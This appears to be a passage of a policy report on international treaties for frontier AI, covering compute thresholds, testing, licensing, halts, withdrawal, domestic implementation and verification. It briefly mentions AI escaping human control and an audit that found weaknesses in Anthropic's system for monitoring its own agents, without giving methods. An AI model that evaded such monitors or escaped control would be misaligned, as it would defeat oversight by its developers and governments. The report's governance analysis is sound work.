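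| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 3.5-fold | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

A limit on chips becomes outdated in the same way. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take about four years to carry out 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which is long enough to make a secret attempt unattractive. But if the compute needed for the same result fell ninefold in two years, the same chips could finish in under six months.

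Some critics therefore reject compute thresholds altogether. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One possible reply is that a strict treaty would slow the decline in the compute needed for a given capability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and check new methods, so limiting compute may also limit their progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many measured gains in efficiency may come from the growing scale of training rather than from a stream of new ideas. If so, these gains should slow when developers can no longer scale up. But this reply applies only to a treaty that restricts compute, because developers who merely have to report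 large training runs can keep scaling.

The other reply is to revise the threshold. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise it, while Heim and Koessler say that a threshold may need revision every couple of months. The ozone treaty's annex procedure would be too slow for this because it takes a year, and at the threefold rate, the compute needed would fall to a third of its earlier level in that time.

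### Reporting and testing

A reporting duty burdens a developer least, because the developer must tell a government about a training run, a test result or an incident but may otherwise carry on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that designers of an incident reporting system must decide which events count, what information to include, who has to report, and who receives the reports. A treaty could answer all four questions once for every party, which would remove much of the duplication between California's, New York's and the EU's rules.

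Some scholars object that reporting can become "transparency washing", in which companies disclose dangers and nothing else changes. The California report replies that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and governments press for improvements, particularly if there is a plan for using the information. This is a fair answer for public reports, but a treaty might keep its reports confidential to protect trade secrets. In that case governments would need some power to act on the reports.

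Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let developers continue developing models unless the models turned out to be too dangerous. It would apply to civilian and military models above a compute threshold set by a network of government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. These institutes, or other public bodies, would test each model during development with access to some or all of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used.

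If the institutes found that an AI system posed an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". The institutes' tests would fill much of the gap that national laws leave in outside testing. Because the tests would take place during development, they could also cover unreleased prototypes, like the one in the July attack on Hugging Face.

The main weakness of any testing duty is the quality of the tests. The British institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model is probably safe in some respect if it fails a test of the relevant dangerous skill, but isn't necessarily dangerous if it passes. For example, a model may answer difficult biology questions and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. A government that halted a valuable model on such evidence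 would face strong criticism.

Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge these limits, which is partly why they add the audits of security and management. They would also let the institutes demand a safety case, which puts more of the burden on the developer, the party that knows the model best. A safety case is a structured argument in which the developer sets out the hazards and the evidence that it has controlled them.

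The proposed treaty is less convincing on who decides whether a model is too dangerous. A national institute may be able to run its most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other governments would have to trust its results. The proposal calls for the United States and China to join, but it has no rule for what happens if the American institute thinks a Chinese model is too dangerous and the Chinese institute disagrees.

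### Licensing and a halt

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, and suggests that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. A regulator could make permission conditional on better security before training starts, instead of trying to fix the finished model.

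One objection to licences is that they burden the industry and favour companies that can afford lawyers. The paper answers that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This answer is persuasive if the threshold is near today's frontier, but much less so for the lowest thresholds in the drafts. A small company or a university department could afford the 16 H100s in the earlier example, which could perform 10²² FLOP in about two weeks.

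The annotated draft from If Anyone Builds It combines licensing with a halt. Under Article I, parties shall not "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence", which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the working rule is a compute limit in Article IV. It bans any "training run exceeding 1e24 FLOP or any post-training run exceeding 1e23 FLOP" (1e24 means 10²⁴). Post-training is further training of a model after its initial run. The draft counts all new training of pre-treaty models as post-training, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by building on an old model.

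Developers would have to report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency in advance and submit all the training code. The draft calls this reporting, but it works like a licence because the agency could refuse a run or order a pause. A developer could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Smaller runs would need no approval. The agency's council could also make exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

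The agency's head could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, if necessary by majority vote. This process is fast enough to keep up with better algorithms. But the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on the 15-member council without a veto, so the United States and China could both be outvoted on how large a model their companies may train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP but starts with a council of only the United States and China. This seems more likely to attract the two countries, though other governments might like it less.

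A halt at 10²⁴ FLOP would be severe. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could train another model on that scale under the treaty without an exception. Companies could keep using the models they already had, so a halt wouldn't remove existing dangers, such as AI agents that can break into other companies' systems.

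Opponents can argue that a halt gives up large and fairly certain benefits, such as medical research, to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Their reply is strong if their estimate of the risk is right. But the researchers surveyed disagreed about the risk, and a government that thinks it is much smaller has little reason to sign.

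A halt also requires limits on research, because better algorithms would otherwise make models below the line increasingly capable. The annotated draft would restrict work on more efficient training methods and AI chips, among other subjects, and an international agency would decide which projects to ban. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here as necessary. They expect it to affect relatively few people, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. Democracies would still probably find this the hardest part to accept, since it would make some scientific publications illegal.

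### When a limit should end

A treaty that only requires reports and tests can last indefinitely, but most people who propose a halt want AI development to resume when it is safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how the parties could decide when it is safe to resume. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute, while some less advanced countries stay outside. The parties would raise the limit in steps whenever they met a "relaxation condition".

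Governments might sign such an agreement for different reasons. Finke mentions AI that escapes human control, failures of military deterrence, misuse such as engineered pandemics, and economic harm such as unemployment. These reasons determine when the agreement has achieved its purpose. If one government joined out of fear of pandemics and another out of fear of unemployment, a reliable way to stop models from helping with biological weapons would satisfy only the first.

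Finke judges each possible condition by four standards: it should track the real level of risk, let everyone tell whether it has been met, leave states enough sovereignty, and ideally have worked in earlier treaties. Finke gives the most weight to tracking risk, followed by sovereignty. The table gives the ratings for the first three standards.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty |
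|---|---|---|---|
| None, so that all parties must consent to end it | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions that the parties choose later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

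Progress in safety tracks the risk best, but nobody has agreed on how much would be enough to lift the limit. The parties could ask a council of experts to decide, although a government might not accept the council's judgement on something so important. Incidents are easier to count, but a period with few incidents among limited models is weak evidence of what stronger ones would do. A country or company that wanted to keep the limit in place could also cause incidents on purpose.

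Finke examined earlier treaties, ranging from naval and nuclear arms control to ozone and climate, and found none that lists achievements that would end it. Several used dates instead. The 1991 START treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years and could be extended by five. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had a minimum term of about 14 years, after which any party could end it with two years' notice, as Japan eventually did.

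Finke recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Unlike the ozone convention, the agreement would impose restrictions from the start.

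The plan gives a lot of power to whichever party worries least about AI. A government that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension, and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that agreement among only some parties might be enough, but a powerful state that lost such a vote might leave.

At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 243-fold over five years, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of that period could match one that would need about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Unless the parties restricted research or kept lowering the limit, it would lose much of its effect before they had to decide whether to relax it.

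A framework convention could deal with some of this by setting different durations for different duties. The convention and a protocol on testing could be permanent, while a separate protocol on a halt could expire unless its parties renewed it. The reporting and testing rules would then stay in force after the halt ended.

### Leaving early

A withdrawal clause lets one state leave while the treaty continues for the others. The best-known example is Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article X requires three months' notice, not the six given in Finke's paper. This gives other states time to persuade the party to stay or to prepare for its departure.

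Only North Korea has used this clause. It gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many parties still don't recognise that withdrawal and consider North Korea bound by the treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states. Both treaties let the departing state judge for itself whether events are extraordinary enough, so the clauses do little to stop a government that is determined to leave.

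Finke recommends that parties to an AI treaty give four months' notice before withdrawing. The worry is that a country outside the agreement could buy enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that saw its rival start building could leave in time to stay ahead. About 72 percent of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites have longer notice periods.

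The annotated draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could sabotage or attack the facilities. These terms would protect the others from a state that joined, learned what it could and then left to build a dangerous model, but they would also make joining far riskier for a government that wasn't sure the treaty would work. A testing treaty could have a short notice period without much danger, because a state that left would gain only the freedom to skip the tests.

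States might still be able to withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows it if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change. Finke thinks the change might qualify if a country outside the treaty suddenly had a chance to overtake the parties. That seems doubtful for an AI treaty, because its negotiators would almost certainly have discussed that possibility.

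## How treaty duties reach companies through domestic law

A government that joins a treaty on frontier AI still has to make its developers comply. If the treaty requires each party to ensure that every new frontier model is independently tested before release, nobody can fine a developer in San Francisco for skipping the test until American law authorizes the fine.

The Chemical Weapons Convention calls on its parties to stop private people in their territory from making or using chemical weapons, but it doesn't apply directly within American law, as Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) explains. The United States ratified the convention in 1997. The next year Congress made it a federal crime to use or possess a chemical weapon, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States*.

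A duty to test models would need more than a criminal law, because someone has to accredit the evaluators, decide when an updated model counts as new, and read the reports. This usually requires a statute that creates and funds a regulator, even in countries where treaties can apply directly.

### Countries where a treaty can apply directly

In monist countries, a treaty becomes part of domestic law once the state has ratified it. The Dutch constitution ranks treaty provisions above Dutch statutes if those provisions bind everyone. Kenya's 2010 constitution makes ratified treaties part of Kenyan law but doesn't settle how they rank against statutes. In dualist countries, such as Britain, a treaty can't change private parties' legal duties until parliament passes a statute implementing it.

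Even in a monist country, judges can apply a treaty to a company only if the treaty's wording is precise enough. The testing article above is probably not, because it requires governments to ensure independent testing but lets them decide who counts as independent. A stricter article might forbid any developer to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until an accredited evaluator has tested it. A Dutch court could perhaps enforce that ban, but nobody could fine the developer without a Dutch statute.

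The stricter wording would also treat competitors unevenly. It might bind a Dutch company as soon as the treaty took effect, but not a British company until Parliament passed a law. Negotiators would probably do better to place the duty on governments and set a deadline for each to have its law in place.

### Getting a treaty through Washington

The American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave the Democrats at least 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. If every senator voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, so 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. The president would also have to support the treaty, but the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI.

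Presidents have other ways to join an international agreement. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it has done for most modern trade agreements. The Democrats will have a large majority in the House, but opponents in the Senate can often require 60 votes, four more than the party has. A president can also join some agreements without any vote in Congress, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement. Such an agreement on AI testing would create a duty to other countries but give the president no new power over developers, and a later president could abandon it easily.

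### When American courts can apply a treaty

The United States combines monist and dualist approaches. Its constitution lists treaties as part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but its courts distinguish self-executing treaties, which they can apply directly, from those that need a statute. Federalist Society's *Medellin v. Texas Part I Self-Execution* traces the distinction to Chief Justice John Marshall, who held in 1829 that an article on land grants in a treaty with Spain needed legislation. Four years later, after looking at the Spanish text, he decided that the same article was self-executing. A small difference in a treaty's wording can therefore determine whether a company has a duty.

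The leading modern case is Medellín v. Texas, from 2008. A treaty required the police to tell José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, that he could ask his consulate for help, but they never did. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had to review cases like his. Oxford University Press' *Medellín v. Texas* recounts that President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply and Texas refused.

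The Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. In a passage quoted in Brooklyn Law School's *Treaty Research Guide*, it held that treaties "are not domestic law unless Congress has either enacted implementing statutes" or the treaty itself shows an intention to be self-executing. The Court noted that a country can go to the UN Security Council if its opponent ignores a ruling of the International Court of Justice, which suggested that the intended remedy was diplomatic, not judicial. It also held that the president couldn't turn the international court's ruling into domestic law by himself.

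The same reasoning would apply to an international AI agency. If the agency found an American model too dangerous to release, its decision would bind the United States but probably not the developer. Even a president who agreed with the agency couldn't order the developer to comply unless an existing statute allowed it.

Within the United States, a later act of Congress can override even a self-executing treaty. American courts would follow the newer act, although the country would then breach its duty to the other parties.

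### Treaties and the American states

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, so opponents of a treaty might argue that regulating AI testing is up to the states. The main answer to them is Missouri v. Holland (1920), a Supreme Court case about migratory birds. Lower federal courts had struck down an early federal law protecting the birds. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld the new law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if a treaty is valid, so is the law that carries it out, according to The New York Times.

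In 2014 the Court had a chance to narrow the rule in *Missouri v. Holland*. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals to hurt her husband's lover, and federal prosecutors charged her under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Court read the act as not covering what it called a purely local crime, so it avoided the constitutional question and left the rule in place. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* counts only three justices who would have put enforceable limits on the subjects of treaties, and two who would have restricted Congress's power to carry them out.

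Congress could almost certainly require AI testing under its power to regulate commerce, with or without a treaty, because developers sell frontier models across state and national borders. The Supreme Court did not consider that power in Bond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014). The more useful lesson of the case is that Congress should draft such a law explicitly, because the Court wanted a clear statement before it would let a federal law reach matters that states usually handle. No treaty can override the Constitution's protection of speech, which could block some of the research bans in proposals to halt AI development.

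What would happen to California's SB 53 depends on how far the duty had travelled:

- If the United States ratified a treaty that needs a statute and Congress passed none, SB 53 would stay as it is.
- If Congress passed a testing act that didn't mention state law, the act would override SB 53 only where a developer couldn't obey both, or where SB 53 got in the way of the act's purpose. A developer can have a model tested and still publish the documents that California wants, so most of SB 53 would survive.
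- If the act expressly displaced state laws on the subject, SB 53 could lose its force even where it didn't conflict with anything.

### The European Union

An EU country can normally make treaties on subjects where it shares power with the Union, but not if a treaty could affect common EU rules. That is why only the Union may conclude the Council of Europe's AI convention. For the same reason, a treaty requiring tests of general-purpose models would probably be for the Union alone to conclude. But members remain responsible for their own national security, so the Union and all 27 members might have to ratify a treaty that also covered models built for armies or intelligence services.

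Lawyers call this a mixed agreement, and it can be slow to take full effect. The EU signed a trade agreement with Canada in 2016, after the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region, delayed it. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, but years later some member states had still not ratified it. Negotiators could avoid much of this delay by covering testing in one instrument and military models in another.

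An international agreement that the EU concludes binds its institutions and all its member states. It ranks above ordinary EU legislation such as the AI Act but below the EU's founding treaties, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in its 2008 Kadi judgment. Of the large AI jurisdictions, the EU comes closest to ranking treaties above its own law.

A treaty's rank in domestic law helps a litigant only if judges are willing to apply the treaty. In 2008 shipping companies asked the Court of Justice to test an EU law on pollution from ships against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Court refused because the convention mainly sets rules between states and doesn't generally give rights to individuals. The same might be true of much of an AI treaty.

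European judges also interpret EU laws to fit treaties the EU has joined, where the wording allows it. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but doesn't require an outside evaluator, and a judge could hardly interpret the text to include one. The EU would have to amend the act to add that requirement. The European Commission could then use its existing power to fine a developer that skipped the outside evaluation.

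### The United Kingdom and China

The British government makes treaties, but it must normally lay them before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The House of Commons can block ratification by repeatedly voting against it. Ratification alone wouldn't give the AI Security Institute the power to require companies to let it test their models. Governments usually get the necessary law through Parliament before they ratify, so that the country isn't in breach when the treaty takes effect.

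In China, the standing committee of the national legislature decides whether to ratify important treaties. The constitution doesn't define the rank of treaties in domestic law, and individual statutes set it subject by subject. A testing duty would therefore most likely reach Chinese laboratories through a new law or regulation. The current rules for generative AI would not be enough because they exempt models that a laboratory keeps in-house.

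### Conflicting treaties

A new AI treaty could also clash with older treaties. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for treaties on the same subject. If all the parties to the older treaty join the newer one, the older one applies only where the two are compatible. If only some of them join, the newer treaty governs relations among those that did. When a state that has joined both deals with a state that has joined only one, the treaty they share applies.

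An AI treaty can give a country a duty that conflicts with one it already has under a trade agreement. Under a 2019 agreement on digital trade, neither the United States nor Japan may require the other's companies to hand over their software's source code as a condition of sale. Suppose Japan and Kenya later join an AI treaty that makes developers show their code to outside evaluators before release, while the United States stays out. Japan would then have a duty to Kenya to require these inspections, but its agreement with the United States would bar it from requiring them of American companies.

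The 2019 agreement has an exception for regulators carrying out a specific inspection, which might solve the problem if a government institute did the evaluation. The exception would be harder to apply to a private evaluator. Lawyers could also dispute whether a model's weights are source code, and whether a trade agreement and an AI treaty deal with the same subject.

Negotiators can prevent some of these disputes with a savings clause, which preserves rules that a treaty or statute might otherwise displace. The disconnection clause in the Council of Europe convention, for example, preserves EU law among EU members. A savings clause can also weaken the treaty that contains it. If the AI treaty preserved every earlier trade agreement, Japan would avoid such a dispute, but American developers might escape part of the inspection there.

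### Floors and ceilings

A minimum duty in a treaty would not by itself protect stricter state laws. A treaty can set a floor, which lets lower levels of government require more than the minimum, but domestic law can still impose a ceiling, which forbids them to do so. For example, a treaty could let the United States exceed the minimum, and Congress could implement the treaty through an act that forbids California to exceed it.

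Congress has been arguing over this choice in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill is a good guide to what a treaty's implementing act might contain, though it is unrelated to any treaty. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

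*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the verifier judge whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new official in the Department of Commerce. This is closer to independent testing than anything in the state laws. But the bill doesn't require an assessment for each release, and a well-funded newcomer with little revenue wouldn't need a verifier. Congress would have to fill both gaps to carry out the testing article.

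The bill would also make its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law allowed them to do so and expressly referred to that procedure. If a treaty required its parties to halt dangerous models, the act implementing it would need such a reference.

As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that replaces this clause with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised bill would preserve state laws that protect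 people more than it does and override weaker ones. The full text wasn't yet public in late November. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Some conflicts under a floor would be easy to resolve. The July text gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, so that deadline would replace California's 15-day limit. Others would be harder, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state law requiring developers to publish more of their test results would help outside researchers, but it could also help someone trying to misuse the model.

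*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA said companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states, and argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the earlier draft containing that proposal to be the best federal framework so far, but harmful overall because it displaced so much state law.

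Fiefia's objection is stronger for a treaty than for a statute. Congress can amend its own act within a year, but a treaty amendment may have to wait for dozens of ratifications. If the treaty set a ceiling on national rules, no country could fix a mistake in the meantime. The small-business argument is also weak at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because hardly any small businesses train models with that much compute. A floor therefore suits frontier AI better, although countries could still require different versions of the same test.

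### Accepting another country's test

Countries can use mutual recognition to avoid repeating tests, even when their laws differ. A European laboratory can test a product against American rules, and American regulators can accept the result. A country takes a bigger step when it accepts that a product meeting only foreign rules is safe enough.

Regulators can take a long time to trust each other's inspections, as the example of medicines shows. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed in principle to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but that part of the deal never worked. They made a new agreement in 2017, and American officials did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all the EU's members until 2019. Drug factory inspections already had settled standards, while evaluators of frontier models still disagree about what a good test looks like.

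*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes organising recognition on a larger scale through an International AI Organization, which would certify countries rather than companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would have to put agreed minimum standards into its own law and show that its regulator could enforce them. The standards might include licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

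Certified countries would then pass laws against importing products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. The organisation could make such laws a condition of certification, so a country would have to enforce the scheme to belong to it. Trager and colleagues note that the organisation wouldn't need powers from a treaty, because each country would enforce the scheme through its own trade law. A framework convention could still help by specifying who sets the standards and how they change.

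Civil aviation is the model for this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it doesn't license pilots or aircraft. If the US regulator, the FAA, finds that a country's supervision falls below ICAO's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China accepts foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences if the foreign requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum, and the EU has a similar rule.

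Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO began, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training would have cut accidents anyway, so these figures don't measure how much the certification system contributed.

Aviation also shows how recognition can fail. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and other regulators largely relied on the FAA's work. After a second fatal crash in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The EU's regulator then did its own review and let the plane return about two months after the FAA did. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so regulators have time for a second review, but they may not have time for one on a frontier model, which its developer may replace within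 months.

### One model in three markets

In a hypothetical case, a large Californian developer has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to sell it in the United States, the EU and Kenya. All three have ratified a treaty with the testing article and a clause on mutual recognition, and Congress has passed an implementing act that sets minimum requirements. An evaluator licensed in the United States tests the model for loss of control and for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, then writes a single report.

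The table shows what each regulator would have to accept and what it could still ask for.

| Regulator | Must accept | May still demand |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | Nothing from abroad, since it supervises the evaluator | Fixes to the model, and new tests after a major change |
| California | The federal test, if state law also required one | Its own published documents, where they protect people more than the federal rule |
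| EU AI Office | That the evaluator ran the listed tests properly | Risk assessments on subjects outside the treaty's list, protection against theft, and incident reports |
| Kenyan regulator | The same as the EU | Tests in Swahili, compliance with data protection law, and conditions on government purchases |

The developer would save the most in Kenya, which could rely on the report without building its own testing institute. In Europe, the developer would avoid repeating the three tests but would still have much work to do under the AI Act.

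Each regulator should be free to draw its own conclusion from the measurements. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. American officials might decide that a model passes because it is very valuable to American industry. Kenya would get a smaller share of those benefits and might face the same danger, so it would have reason to reject that conclusion even if it accepted the measurements. A treaty that recognised only the measurements would save less money than one that also recognised the conclusions, but more governments could agree to it.

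The need for secrecy would cause problems sooner. A full report might explain how the evaluators got the model to find a flaw in a power grid's software, and sending it to every treaty party would spread dangerous information. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from American freedom-of-information requests, and its summary lists federal and state officials, but no foreign officials, among the recipients of audit and incident reports. Kenya's government might learn only that the model had passed. The European AI Office could demand more from the developer directly because it controls access to a large market, but Kenya has much less leverage.

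Trager and colleagues would have the regulator in the developer's home country keep technical secrets and act as a "firewall". The international organisation would check that regulator's laws and competence instead of reading every report. Trager and colleagues also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which persuaded governments to share intelligence by limiting it to a few staff and punishing leaks. They accept that countries with frontier developers would still withhold some information. This is a serious limit, because foreign governments would most want to see the evidence in those cases.

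Even if no information were secret, a treaty party could reject an evaluation because it distrusted the evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its own verifier, and the verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A European official might reasonably distrust this arrangement, since US regulators let Boeing employees do part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry, and foreign regulators could use those reports. The treaty could also let each party name some of the evaluators, or repeat a test when it had a specific reason for doubt.

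The report would also go out of date when the developer changed the model. Under the bill, a verifier must file a new report within seven days of deciding that its earlier finding no longer holds. If the new report went only to the US government, Kenyan hospitals and banks could keep using a model that the verifier no longer considered clean. The treaty would need to require that new reports go to every regulator that had relied on the first one, and to let each regulator suspend sales while it investigated.

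## Checking compliance and dealing with holdouts

Kenya could rely on an American test of a frontier model only if it had some assurance that the test was honest and that the developer wasn't running a second, untested model elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declarations are true and that they are complete. Today's methods are much better at the first task than the second.

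### What an international body could check

Declarations are the easiest evidence to obtain. A developer or its government states how much compute a training run used, which model it produced, and where the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU, Britain nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check such figures. Cloud companies' billing records offer a partial check today, because they show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But they don't cover developers that own their chips, and a customer can split a job among several providers. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise the work.

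Incident reports show how models behave outside planned tests. A body that received them from many countries might notice that one model had caused small intrusions in five places. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) points out that no shared system for this exists across borders. Developers' reports also omit whatever the developers miss or hide. The July break-in was reported by its victim, Hugging Face, so the body should accept reports from victims too.

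Whistleblowers could reveal some violations that other checks miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A programme that works in California might fail in a country that jails people for talking to foreign inspectors.

**Audits inside a developer** began only this year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March, one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access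 the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Auditors inside a company can learn things that an outside test can't show, such as whether anyone reads the alerts when an internal agent misbehaves. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host more of these auditors. Charnock and colleagues want them to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government. For now, each company decides which auditors to let in. A treaty could give auditors a right of entry and let them report to an international body as well. They would still miss projects they didn't know about, such as one in a military laboratory.

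**Inspecting data centres** needs no new technology and could start immediately if governments allowed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing, so inspectors could also account for how chip time is used. The operator would list its jobs, and the inspectors would rerun some of them on computers that both sides trust, then check that the unexplained hours were too few for a violation.

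Suppose a site has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which inspectors can account for 7 million. At half the chips' top speed, the missing 200,000 hours would allow about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP of training. That is below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but three months of such gaps would exceed it. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, it would take about 23 years of such gaps to reach it.

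The accounting method isn't ready, partly because rival states have no computers that both trust. Baker and colleagues think that sensors attached to chips, or security features built into them, could eventually handle much of the verification, but that without substantial further research, states could probably get around them. A testing treaty also requires checking that customers receive the same model the evaluators tested. A secure area on the chip could confirm this without revealing the model's weights, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could keep such an area safe from a well-resourced state.

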